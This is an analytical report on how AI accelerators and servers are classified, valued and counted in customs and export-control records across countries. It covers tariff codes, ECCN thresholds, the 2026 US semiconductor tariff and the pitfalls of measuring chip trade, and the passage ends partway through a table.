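Classification can depend as much on the equipment around a board as on the board itself. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Protest and Application for Further Review No 3029-18-100036; Classification of Cryptocurrency Miners* (2020) dealt with the Pandaminer B3 Plus, a mining machine built from eight ordinary NVIDIA GTX 1060 graphics cards, with a control board, fans, and network and USB ports. From the outside it looked much like a small GPU server, and the importer's insurer argued that it was a computer or, failing that, a part of one.

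The agency rejected both arguments. Under the test that American courts have approved, a machine is freely programmable if people can write applications for it, it doesn't impose artificial limits on those applications, and it accepts new ones. Owners of the Pandaminer could not install or remove programs or attach a hard drive. It wasn't a part either, because the owner needed a computer only to set it up. After that, it communicated with other miners over the internet and did its calculations alone. The agency classified it under 8543.70.99, a residual line for electrical machines with functions of their own.

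Atlas Power's servers were also used only for mining, but Wang found that they were computers because Atlas could have replaced their software. The agency had drawn the same distinction for consumer electronics. In 2001 it decided that Palm's handheld organizers were computers because they accepted applications from other companies. A year later it decided that Sony's PlayStation 2 was not a computer because it accepted only Sony's specially designed discs.

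A manufacturer could move an AI server out of heading 8471, without changing its chips, by locking it to the manufacturer's own programs. The code for the eight cards in the Pandaminer, a locked mining machine, also depends on how they are imported. American officers would probably classify the cards under 8473.30 if they arrived separately. The cards would be classified under 8471.50 as part of an open server, but were classified under 8543.70 as part of the Pandaminer.

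Accelerators in their own enclosures can fall outside the line for printed circuit boards. SambaNova asked to use that line, 8473.30.1180, which Atlas also used, for an AI chassis imported without its processors. U.S. Customs and Border Protection replied that a chassis with power supplies, fans and several boards was more than a circuit board, and classified it under 8473.30.5100, for other computer parts. In 2025, the agency classified the external enclosure with an RTX 5090 under the same line. An analyst who looked for accelerators only among American imports of printed circuit boards would therefore miss those that arrive in an enclosure.

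Wang's decision supports the agency's choice of 8473.30 for the finished RTX 5090 box. But she didn't apply the test for a unit, so her decision doesn't remove the conflict with the SambaNova letter, which accepted that a working chassis would be a unit.

### Practice in Europe and Asia

The European Union's position is clearer. The European Commission's undated guide for traders, *Classifying computers and software*, puts graphics cards in 8471.80 and expressly includes 3D graphics accelerators. The Commission treats expansion cards in general as complete units rather than parts. The United States and the European Union have swapped positions since 2000. The United States had proposed 8471.80 for plug-in cards, over European opposition, but now uses 8473.30 for GPU hardware.

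Individual European rulings follow the guide. An Irish ruling from 2021, listed in the Trade Hub's rulings database *Customs Search*, puts graphics cards with up to 2 gigabytes of memory in 8471.80. Those are small consumer cards, and the guide doesn't mention AI accelerators by name. But an accelerator board also plugs into a computer and computes for it, so a European customs officer would have little reason to choose another code.

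The guide also differs from American practice in other ways that affect AI hardware. The Commission treats a motherboard as a computer only if it has both its CPU and its memory. In the United States, the CPU alone seems to be enough, so a board shipped with a CPU but no memory could be classified as a part in Europe and a computer in the United States. The Commission also lists CPUs, which often come with a heat sink, as computer parts in 8473.30, while a packaged processor without a heat sink belongs in 8542.31. An attached heat sink could therefore lead two countries to classify the same processor under different headings.

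Asian practice is harder to establish, even though most of the disputed chip shipments pass through Asia. According to Treayo, a website that compiles national tariffs, Thailand has a line for sound cards or video cards within 8471.80. Malaysia probably has the same line, because both countries base their tariffs on a regional eight-digit list. That would make 8471.80 the natural choice for a graphics card there. However, a board with no display output is not obviously a "video card", and a broker might well declare it as a part.

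China and Taiwan could each classify accelerator boards under either code. China and Malaysia had delegates at the session that settled the video card question. Taiwan did not, because it isn't a member of the organization, though its tariff uses the same six-digit codes. Attendance is weak evidence of which code a country uses, because the committee's opinions guide national officers without binding them, as American practice shows. Anyone comparing Chinese or Taiwanese records of accelerator boards with another country's should check both subheadings.

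### One shipment, two false gaps

When countries classify the same goods differently, a shipment can be recorded as an export in one category and an import in another. Suppose an American company sells 100 accelerator boards to a data-center operator in Ireland for $300,000 each, or $30 million in total. The exporter declares them under 8473.30, following American practice, while the importer follows the European guide and uses 8471.80.

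Suppose also that the United States sends Ireland $50 million of other computer parts and $10 million of other computer units in the same month, and that both countries code those goods identically. The example leaves out freight, insurance and every other cause of disagreement.

| | US record: exports to Ireland | Irish record: imports from the US | Irish figure minus US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
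| 8473.30 (parts and accessories) | $80 million | $50 million | −$30 million |
| 8471.80 (other units) | $10 million | $40 million | +$30 million |
| Both codes together | $90 million | $90 million | $0 |

An analyst who checked only 8473.30 would conclude that more than a third of the parts exported from the United States never reached Ireland. Under 8471.80 alone, Ireland would appear to have imported four times as much as the United States sent. Adding the sizes of the two gaps would give $60 million of unexplained trade, twice the value of the shipment, even though every board arrived and both traders declared what they believed to be correct.

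The surplus under 8471.80 is the more likely of the two to mislead anyone looking for smuggled chips, because it resembles the gap that Juniewicz treated as a possible sign of smuggling from Malaysia to China. That gap was in server trade, though, and countries have less room to classify servers differently. A classification difference is much more likely to be mistaken for smuggling in comparisons of accelerator boards.

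### Adding the codes together

The bottom row of the table suggests a simple remedy, combining the two codes before comparing countries. This works completely if both countries always use one of the two, but it doesn't help when either country uses a third code.

An analyst could cover those cases by adding more codes: 8542.31 for processors with heat sinks, 8471.50 for boards that count as computers in one country, and 8543.70 for locked machines. But each added code also covers a lot of unrelated trade. Base, the website that compiles American trade data, puts US imports at about $971 million a month under 8543.70.99 alone, a catch-all line for electrical machines that fit nowhere else.

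A larger total also makes real losses harder to see. If ten of the boards bound for Ireland, worth $3 million in total, disappeared on the way, the combined figures would be $90 million and $87 million, a gap of 3.3%. If the analyst also included $900 million of servers, the gap would shrink to 0.3%, which is smaller than the gap of about 2% that freight and insurance alone produced in the earlier example of a sale to Malaysia.

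Combining codes can hide deliberate deception, too. If servers labeled as electric components, like those seized in Malaysia, got through and the buyer declared them correctly, the exporting country would record fewer servers and more components than the importing country. An honest disagreement over classification produces the same opposite gaps, and adding the codes together would cancel them out. It is therefore worth calculating the gap for each code as well as for the codes combined. Opposite gaps of similar size that persist for years probably reflect a settled difference in how the two countries classify the goods. If the gaps appear suddenly, the cause could be a new customs ruling, a new supplier or false paperwork, and only the underlying declarations can show which.

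The combined total also hides most of the detail about what the goods were. Irish rulings place USB docking stations and a laptop case with a built-in card reader in 8471.80, and the European guide puts empty computer cases in 8473.30. The American lines for circuit boards and the Thai line for video cards are lost in any comparison made at six digits. If the combined figure doubled, an analyst could not tell whether accelerator boards or docking stations were the cause.

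## Why tariff codes and export-control categories do not match

A laptop memory module and a board with eight of NVIDIA's H200 accelerators can enter the United States under the same tariff code, but only the accelerator board needs a U.S. license to go to China. Customs law classifies goods mainly by what they are because its main purpose is to set duties, whereas export-control law classifies them by what they can do in order to keep certain capabilities from certain buyers.

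The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, maintains the US list of controlled goods. Each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN), such as 3A090. The first digit is the broad category, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter A marks physical goods rather than software or technical know-how.

A company that exports an AI server from the United States classifies it twice. For the tariff code, it must decide whether the server is a complete computer. For the ECCN, it needs to know the speed of each processor inside, sometimes the area of the silicon, and whether the manufacturer markets the processor for data centers, none of which affects the tariff code.

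### How the controls measure a chip

The main measure in the controls is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and running an AI model consists largely of these operations. Manufacturers usually count each one as two operations in their datasheets, which is why the formula contains a 2. An exporter can therefore calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

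If a chip works at several precisions, the highest result counts. The exporter must also ignore sparsity, a technique that skips zeros in the data and lets manufacturers advertise twice the ordinary speed.

The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The applicable area includes only logic dies (pieces of silicon that process data) with the non-planar transistors used in modern chips. The density test makes it harder for sellers to avoid the controls by supplying many small, efficient chips that each fall below the main TPP threshold but that the buyer can combine.

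The Bureau of Industry and Security's February 2025 correction, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, gives the thresholds for processors in entry 3A090. A chip falls under a paragraph of that entry if it meets either set of thresholds for that paragraph.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
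| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200 with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without it. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the main threshold. The die measures 814 square millimeters, so the performance density is about 19.4. The H200 falls under 3A090.a on either test.

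NVIDIA's H20 has a die of the same size but performs only 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It fails both tests for 3A090.b, one because its TPP is below 2,400 and the other because its density is below 3.2, so it is outside 3A090. In 2025 the US government imposed a license requirement on H20 sales to China by notifying NVIDIA directly, without changing the thresholds. Even a correct ECCN therefore doesn't always show whether an exporter needs a license.

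Whether a chip is controlled can depend as much on its intended market as on its specifications. NVIDIA's RTX 5080, a graphics processor for gaming PCs, has a TPP of about 3,600 and a die of 378 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of about 9.5. Those numbers would put it in 3A090.a, but a note to the entry exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if the manufacturer neither designs nor markets them for data centers.

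### Computers, boards and memory

A separate entry, 4A090, covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain 3A090 chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the original controls.

Some of that equipment already had an ECCN for another reason, such as its encryption functions. At first, the rules referred only to any other listed item that met the performance limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that phrase with new ".z" paragraphs in nine existing entries, including 4A003.z for computers and 5A992.z for certain products with encryption. Two AI servers with the same accelerators can therefore have different ECCNs if their security features differ.

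The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added a separate paragraph for high-bandwidth memory, 3A090.c, in December 2024. It controls memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, calculated by dividing the memory's bandwidth by the area of its package or stack. A stack that moves 819 gigabytes per second, a typical speed for the HBM3 generation, and occupies 110 square millimeters has a density of about 7.4. An ordinary PC memory chip is far below 1.

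According to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered every high-bandwidth stack then in production to exceed the threshold. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets certain exporters ship stacks with a density below 3.3, subject to conditions. Paragraph 3A090.c doesn't apply to memory that shares a package with a processor if the package's dominant function is processing. The memory in an H200 is therefore part of a 3A090.a item, while the same stack shipped alone falls under 3A090.c.

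The newest rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. It extends license requirements to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts shipments there to companies with American headquarters or parents if the exporter reports them. Neither the rule's summary nor Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists any change to the thresholds in 3A090.

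The rule also introduced a license requirement for an exporter anywhere that knows its goods will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies based in China or certain other countries. By the formula above, about 758 H200s would reach that level, or roughly 95 servers with eight accelerators each. The data center may be in a country to which the exporter could otherwise ship freely. No tariff code could identify such a shipment, because whether a server needs a license may depend on who will rent it.

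### Where the two systems diverge

The same tariff code can cover both controlled and uncontrolled goods. The table uses the codes from the earlier comparison of hardware forms and includes only the AI-hardware controls, since some ordinary goods have other ECCNs.

| Goods | Tariff code | AI-hardware control |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged H200 processor | 8542.31 | 3A090.a |
| Microcontroller for a washing machine | 8542.31 | None |
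| High-bandwidth memory stack | 8542.32 | 3A090.c |
| Ordinary PC memory chip | 8542.32 | None |
| Board with eight H200s | 8473.30 or 8471.80 | 4A090 or a ".z" paragraph |
| Laptop memory module | 8473.30 | None |
| Server with eight H200s | 8471.50 | 4A090 or a ".z" paragraph |
| Server with eight H20s | 8471.50 | None, although sales to China have required a license |
| Ordinary office server | 8471.50 | None |

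A single export-control entry can also span several tariff codes. Entry 4A090 covers goods in at least three, because it applies to boards as well as complete servers. An analyst who also wanted to include bare H200s, which fall under 3A090.a, would have to search a fourth code.

The categories also change at different times. The United States has revised its chip controls repeatedly under the current edition of the Harmonized System. The original controls considered both processing speed and the speed of connections between chips, so they did not cover NVIDIA's A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections. The 2023 revision dropped connection speed from the test and brought the A800 under control, but the chip's tariff code did not change. A statistical series for that code would therefore combine A800s that needed a license with earlier ones that did not.

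A chip's control status can depend on which company ships it. In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that a factory making chips to another company's design may be unable to verify their performance, because the customer may misstate it and a contract may prevent the factory from studying the design. Another company may also later package the chip into a product that exceeds the control thresholds.

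BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a when a chip factory or packaging company exports them. The exporter can overcome the presumption, for example with a statement of the chip's performance from an approved designer. In some cases, it can instead show that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers in some countries. The presumption doesn't apply to other exporters, so two companies exporting identical chips can face different requirements.

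Even a chip factory can struggle to establish a chip's performance, so a customs officer has little chance of doing so by inspecting a closed server. The officer can compare the model number with a datasheet, but this works only if the label is accurate.

### Correlation tables and high-priority lists

Governments try to match tariff codes with export-control categories using correlation tables. The European Commission publishes one for the European Union's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. One tariff code can correspond to many control categories, and vice versa, so the table can't convert codes from one system to the other.

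When an exporter enters a tariff code that might cover controlled goods, customs software can require either a license or a statement that the goods aren't on the control list. European exporters make that statement with the document code Y901. The software can't check whether the statement is true, but investigators can use the record of it if the statement turns out to be false.

High-priority lists serve a similar purpose in enforcement. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom drew up the Common High Priority List, which contains about 50 six-digit codes for goods that Russia sought for its weapons. It includes 8542.31, for processors, and 8471.50, for computers. Banks and exporters use the list to decide which transactions to examine more closely.

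A list of tariff codes works better for the restrictions on Russia than for the restrictions on AI chips. Russian weapons contain many ordinary components, and the United States wrote some of its license requirements for Russia using tariff codes. For those goods, the code can show that an exporter needs a license. By contrast, the controls on AI hardware restrict only computers with sufficiently powerful chips and leave most computers unaffected.

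Suppose a port handles 1,000 shipments under 8471.50 in a month, and 20 contain controlled accelerators. A list that included the code would flag all 1,000, so officers would have to examine 50 shipments for each one that contained controlled accelerators. If an exporter declared a twenty-first shipment of accelerators as power supplies, the list would miss it unless it also included the code for power supplies. Officers can use the list to decide where to start looking, but the number of flagged shipments is almost useless for estimating how many accelerators passed through the port.

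### A tariff with performance thresholds

The US semiconductor tariff of January 2026, which covers 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, combines the two systems. Under the proclamation's annex in the Federal Register, the 25% duty applies only to goods that are, or contain, a logic chip within one of two performance windows:

- a TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500, with total memory bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 gigabytes per second;
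- a TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with total memory bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 gigabytes per second.

The annex defines TPP in almost the same words as the export controls do. Memory bandwidth is the combined speed of the connections between the processor and its own memory chips. The test applies to each processor separately, so a combined TPP of over 126,000 does not exempt a server with eight H200s from the tariff.

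Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026) reports that the accompanying White House fact sheet names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as the targets. Both chips meet the criteria, based on the manufacturers' published specifications. The table compares them with similar accelerators, using speeds without sparsity.

| Accelerator | Calculation of TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Inside a window? |
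|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100, module version | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 3,350 | No, memory too slow |
| NVIDIA H200, module version | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes, the first |
| NVIDIA H200 NVL, plug-in card | 1,670.5 × 8 = 13,364 | 4,800 | No, TPP too low |
| AMD MI300X | 2,614.9 × 8 = 20,919 | 5,300 | No, memory too slow |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 × 8 = 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes, the second |
| NVIDIA B200 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 8,000 | No, both figures too high |

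All six have a TPP far above 4,800 and fall under 3A090.a, but only two are within the tariff's ranges. The plug-in version of the H200 seems to fall just outside them, although the fact sheet does not distinguish between versions.

The upper limits are odd if the aim was to tax advanced chips. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, describes the tariff as a way to tax AI accelerators but not laptops. A minimum TPP would have been enough for that, with no reason to exempt the much faster B200.

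The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) offers a better explanation. It links the tariff to President Trump's December 2025 plan to allow H200 sales to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. Under a license policy that BIS introduced at the same time as the tariff, certain chips made abroad had to come to the United States for independent testing before they could go on to China. Importing them for testing would trigger the 25% duty. Faster chips such as the B200 were not part of this arrangement, so there was no such trade to tax.

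The tariff's lack of refunds for re-exported chips supports this reading. The US government often refunds import duties when a company re-exports the goods, which is known as drawback. The proclamation rules out drawback, so the government keeps the duty after the chips leave for China.

### Why the tariff leaves out bare chips

The proclamation lists three codes but omits heading 8542, which covers packaged processors, and gives no reason. The annex covers goods that are themselves logic chips, but heading 8542 takes precedence for such chips. A bare H200 would therefore not normally fall under any of the three codes, so that part of the annex's wording has almost no effect.

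One likely reason is that NVIDIA and AMD sell these accelerators mainly as modules and servers, which reach the United States already assembled. Another is that a duty on bare processors would raise the cost of assembling boards in the United States, while the proclamation aims to encourage American companies to manufacture products that contain chips.

According to Cassidy Levy Kent, the separate US duties on Chinese semiconductors apply to codes in chapters 28, 38 and 85 and don't overlap with the January tariff. A Chinese-made processor could therefore face those duties as a bare chip under heading 8542, and the January tariff after assembly onto a board.

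### What importers must declare

Importers of anything in the three codes must say how the tariff applies to it. They do this with a special heading from Chapter 99 of the American tariff, which they enter alongside the ordinary code. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) sets out the choices:

| Special heading | What the importer states about the goods | Extra duty |
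|---|---|---|
| 9903.79.01 | Within a performance window, with no exception claimed | 25% |
| 9903.79.02 | Outside both performance windows | 0% |
| 9903.79.03 | For use in a US data center | 0% |
| 9903.79.04 | For repairs or replacements in the United States | 0% |
| 9903.79.05 | For research and development in the United States | 0% |
| 9903.79.06 | For use by a US startup | 0% |
| 9903.79.07 | For consumer electronics outside data centers, including gaming and cars | 0% |
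| 9903.79.08 | For civil industry outside data centers, such as factory robotics | 0% |
| 9903.79.09 | For use by the US public sector | 0% |

Headings 9903.79.03 to 9903.79.09 cover goods that would otherwise be subject to the duty. The data-center exception applies only if the facility has more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load dedicated to AI. The startup exception uses the securities-law definition of an "emerging growth company."

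The importer of a $400,000 server with eight H200 modules declares 9903.79.03 and pays no extra duty if the server is going to a large new AI data center in Texas. If the same server is coming in for testing before export to China, the importer declares 9903.79.01 and pays $100,000 in extra duty, because the duty applies to the value of the whole server. A rack of much faster GB300 accelerators enters under 9903.79.02, the same special heading as an office PC.

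The headings therefore add performance to the customs record, but in a form that does little to help count accelerators. Heading 9903.79.02 covers both the slowest and the fastest computers, and the headings for particular uses record only the importer's intended use. White & Case note that the initial instructions didn't explain how importers should prove their claims, although US customs rules require supporting documents for other goods whose duty depends on use.

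Published statistics may not identify the goods covered by the special heading, because customs officials tell importers to report the value of the goods under the ordinary tariff code, with the special heading as an additional entry. A monthly total for 8471.50 alone doesn't separate H200 servers from other computers. Any permanent tariff code based on performance would also need a rule for updating its thresholds, or new chips would soon fall outside it.

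### The tariff since January

The tariff raised little from ordinary AI imports in its first months. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers paid it on almost none of the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026. Hsiao credits the data-center exception, but that can explain only part of the result, because faster accelerators and ordinary computers fall outside the performance windows and would owe nothing even without the exception.

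The same point applies to estimates of what removing the exception would cost. Stan cites a study for a technology trade association that estimates a 25% duty on data centers would cost $90 billion a year. A cost that large implies a tariff on AI servers in general. If the government removed the exception but kept the windows, data centers would pay the duty only on equipment with the H200 modules, the MI325X or other chips of very similar performance.

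The Commerce Department had to update the president on the data-center chip market by July 1, 2026. According to Stan, the government had published no such report by August 27, and the tariff was unchanged. In late November, the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026) reported that new American tariffs aimed at industrial overcapacity would exclude semiconductors because they already had their own tariff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that a broad semiconductor tariff is planned, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). A broad tariff might not need performance thresholds, and importers would then no longer have a reason to declare whether their products meet them.

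### Control categories in export filings

American export filings carry the ECCN and a license code as well as the tariff code, so BIS and the Census Bureau could separate 4A090 exports from other exports under 8471.50.

License codes can be specific. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*, a government notice to exporters, introduced code C71 for shipments that use the high-bandwidth memory exception. Oracle's *New BIS License Type C71*, a guide for users of the company's trade software, lists 3A090 as the mandatory ECCN for that code. Officials can use C71 to separate memory shipped under the exception from processors that share the same ECCN.

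Outside researchers can't identify controlled exports from the monthly trade totals, which omit both the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and the license code. Federal law also keeps individual export filings confidential. A smuggler who describes accelerators as ordinary computer parts can also leave both the correct tariff code and the correct ECCN out of the filing.

Even complete access to these filings would leave a large gap, because they cover only goods that leave the United States. American controls also apply to many foreign-made chips if their production relies on American technology. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule kept these controls worldwide for advanced chips. An AI server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia may need an American license, but its exporter files no American export declaration. In public trade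 statistics, the shipment appears only in the Taiwanese and Malaysian totals.

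## What the declared value and quantity measure

When a factory in Taiwan ships AI servers to Malaysia, the published totals give the value of the goods and, for many codes, a quantity. Neither figure is a count of accelerators, because the value depends on what the buyer paid for and the quantity depends on what the tariff treats as one item.

### The price of the sale

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including the United States, China, Malaysia and Taiwan, value imports under the WTO's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VII*. Its main measure is transaction value rather than list price. Transaction value is the total the buyer pays or owes the seller for the goods in a sale for export to the importing country, plus certain additions.

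Customs authorities can reject the contract price if it depends on a condition whose value they can't determine. For example, a supplier might offer cheap accelerators only to customers who also buy a set number of its network switches. Some restrictions on the buyer also disqualify a price, but limits on where the buyer may resell the goods do not, so customs can still use the contract price when the contract forbids resale to China.

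For AI hardware, the most important addition to the invoice price is the value of components that the buyer supplies to the manufacturer. Suppose a cloud company buys eight accelerators for $280,000, gives them to a server manufacturer, and pays $120,000 for the rest of the server. The manufacturer's invoice is for $120,000, but the importer must declare $400,000. The treaty covers only imports, so the exporting country could record $120,000 if the manufacturer declares its invoice price. If the importer also leaves out the accelerators' value, the AI server will look like an expensive ordinary server in both countries' records.

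The same rule applies to design work that the buyer supplies free of charge, but only if the work took place outside the importing country. A company that designs an accelerator in California and hires a Taiwanese factory to build it may have to add design costs to the customs value when importing it into Ireland, but not into the United States. Identical accelerators can therefore have different customs values in the two countries.

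Importers must also add any license fees they have to pay as a condition of the sale, and any later earnings from the goods that go back to the seller. If a chip company takes a share of the revenue from renting out servers it sold, that share is part of the customs value.

### Related companies and goods without a sale

Many AI servers move between branches of one company, which can set the price to suit its tax position. The treaty treats two companies as related if, for example, one controls the other or the same shareholder owns at least 5% of both. Customs officers can still accept the price if the relationship did not influence it, which the importer can show by comparing it with prices charged to unrelated buyers. Officers need to investigate only if they have doubts, and they may have little reason to look closely at computers, which often enter free of duty.

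If a purchasing subsidiary in Singapore buys servers for $400,000 each and sells them to its sister company in Malaysia for $440,000 each, the markup raises the value of Malaysia's imports of these servers by 10% without adding any accelerators.

Sometimes there is no sale at all, as when a company moves its own servers to a data center abroad. U.S. Customs and Border Protection considered this problem for electric motors returning from repair in Mexico. Because the importer already owned the motors, there was no transaction value. In such cases, officers go through the treaty's other methods in order:

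1. the price of identical goods from the same country, sold to the same importing country at about the same time;
2. the price of similar goods, on the same conditions;
3. the resale price in the importing country, minus the usual markup, local transport and taxes;
4. the cost of production, plus the usual profit and expenses;
5. any other reasonable method that uses data available in the importing country.

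The importer can ask to reverse the order of the third and fourth methods. Even under the last method, customs officers can't use a minimum value or the seller's export price to another country. These rules make the declared values of used hardware especially hard to interpret. A company that moves 1,000 two-year-old servers might declare far less than it originally paid, even though the number of accelerators hasn't changed.

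According to the International Monetary Fund's *Balance of Payments and International Investment Position Compilation Guide*, trade statistics record goods sent abroad for assembly or other processing whenever they enter or leave a country, even if their owner stays the same. Balance-of-payments statistics, which track transactions between residents of different countries, leave such goods out. The two can therefore differ widely for a country that assembles AI servers.

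Assembly also leads to double counting. If a Taiwanese company sends $3 million of compute trays to Mexico and ships the finished rack to the United States at a value of $3.6 million, the two importing countries together record $6.6 million for the same 72 accelerators.

### Software, support and exchange rates

AI servers often come with software and a support contract, and the wording of the invoice can determine whether these count toward the customs value. Under the WTO treaty, the value excludes maintenance and technical assistance after import if the seller lists them separately from the price of the goods. A $400,000 server with a separately listed $40,000 support contract has a customs value of $400,000, but the value may be $440,000 if the seller charges a single price for both.

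A special customs rule for software lets countries value a disk or tape without counting the software on it. TariffLens' *Valuation of CD-ROM subscription software* reproduces an American ruling that follows this approach. The WCO's *Decisions taken by the Committee on Customs Valuation* dates the rule's adoption to September 24, 1984. In 2014, Uruguay proposed an update because customs could value the same software at $5 on a CD-ROM and $1,000 on a USB key, according to Baker McKenzie's *WTO Committee on Customs Valuation looks to update decision on valuation* (2014).

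The 1984 rule does not treat a server as a carrier for software, so $20,000 of software that the manufacturer installs before shipping and includes in the price normally adds $20,000 to the server's customs value. Software that the customer buys separately and downloads after the server arrives normally adds nothing, unless the customer had to pay for the license to buy the server.

Currency conversion can also change the recorded value. The treaty requires officers to use an exchange rate published by the importing country, but lets each country choose between the rate at export and the rate at import. Suppose Malaysian customs converts a $400,000 server into 1.68 million ringgit at 4.20 ringgit to the dollar. If a statistician later converts that figure back to dollars at 4.10, the server appears to have cost about $410,000, or 2.4% more than its price.

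### Freight and insurance

Import values normally include international freight and insurance (CIF) and export values don't (FOB), so an analyst comparing them has to adjust for these costs. Some countries, such as Canada and Mexico, have published some of their import data only at FOB value, and those figures don't need the adjustment.

A traditional allowance is 10%, which the IMF long used in its database of trade between countries. Gong (1994), in *Improving the Estimation Methodology of Monthly Data in Direction of Trade Statistics*, called that uniform figure inappropriate and recommended factors derived from past data. The IMF kept it until March 2017, then switched to 6%, based on an OECD average for 1995 to 2014 (Marini, Dippelsman and Stanger, 2018, *New Estimates for Direction of Trade Statistics*). The IMF now uses the allowance only for countries that have never reported their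 trade by partner.

Even 6% is probably too high for AI servers. Fiallos, Liberatore and Cassimon (2024), in *CIF/FOB margins*, describe the OECD's more recent estimates, which use this formula:

Margin = (CIF value − FOB value) ÷ CIF value

The margin averaged 4.9% worldwide in 2022. For US imports, it averaged around 3% overall and, from 1995 to 2022, 1.1% for goods from neighboring Mexico. Margins also vary by product. In 2022 they were about 14.2% for copra (dried coconut), but 2% for aircraft and 0.2% for coins, because transport costs are smaller relative to the price of expensive goods.

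Those estimates don't separate air freight from sea freight, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the cost for a server. Suppose a $400,000 server weighs 200 kilograms when packed, air freight costs $10 per kilogram, and insurance costs 0.5% of the server's value. Freight and insurance would then cost $2,000 each, for a total of $4,000, or 1% of the price. For the total to reach 10%, air freight would have to cost $190 per kilogram.

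Too large an allowance for freight and insurance can create a false gap. In the earlier example of ten servers sold to Malaysia, the United States recorded $4.02 million and Malaysia recorded $4.10 million. An analyst who divided the Malaysian figure by 1.10 to remove these charges would get about $3.73 million, and roughly $290,000 of exports would seem to be missing even though every server had arrived.

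The United States publishes both CIF and FOB-type values for its imports by product, so analysts can calculate the margin for 8471.50 directly instead of using a general allowance. They can also use that margin as a guide to similar shipments elsewhere. Estimating freight from the gap between two countries' records is much less reliable. Marini and colleagues note that world imports exceeded world exports by only about 1.5% in 2015, far less than the estimated cost of freight and insurance, because many other discrepancies also affect the totals.

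### What counts as one item

The declared quantity avoids the problems of price, but one item can contain anywhere from 0 to 72 accelerators. The American export code for servers, 8471.50.01.50, uses the number of items as its unit, according to Base's *Schedule B 8471.50.01.50*. The small AMD motherboard that U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified in July 2026 has the corresponding import code, so it would count as one item, as would a full rack.

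The US tariff gives little guidance on how to count a machine made of several computers. The USITC text of Chapter 84 has a statistical note that wind turbine blades "shall be counted individually and not as blade sets", but no such note for compute trays. The natural reading is that a complete rack is one item, though an importer who declared 18 trays would be describing the same hardware.

The table shows how 72 accelerators might appear in the records.

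| Form on arrival | Likely code | Number of items | Accelerators per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged chips | 8542.31 | 72 | 1 |
| Baseboards with eight accelerators | 8473.30 or 8471.80 | 9 | 8 |
| Servers with eight accelerators | 8471.50 | 9 | 8 |
| Compute trays | 8471.50 | 18 | 4 |
| Full rack | 8471.50 | 1 | 72 |

Trade data may not include a count of baseboards. Many countries measure computer parts under 8473.30 by weight because the category ranges from empty cases to eight-accelerator boards. Units vary between countries, so an analyst should check them before comparing quantities.

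The American export code that comes closest to counting accelerators is 8542.31.00.40, for bare graphics processors, which Base's *Schedule B 8542.31.00.40* lists by number of items. But the code includes gaming processors and leaves out accelerators already on boards or in servers.

### Converting $1 billion into accelerators

Since the number of items says so little, analysts usually start from the value. The calculation is simple:

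Accelerators = recorded value × AI share × accelerators per machine ÷ price per machine

The AI share is the proportion of the recorded value that comes from machines with accelerators. Suppose a country records $1 billion of imports under 8471.50. The example assumes that each server holds eight accelerators and costs roughly $407,000, the value Malaysian customs gave each of the servers it seized in October 2026. Racks usually sell under private contracts, so the example uses two assumed prices for a rack of 72 accelerators.

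| Machine and price | Price per accelerator | Accelerators if AI share is 50% | Accelerators if AI share is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, $407,000 | $50,900 | 9,800 | 19,700 |
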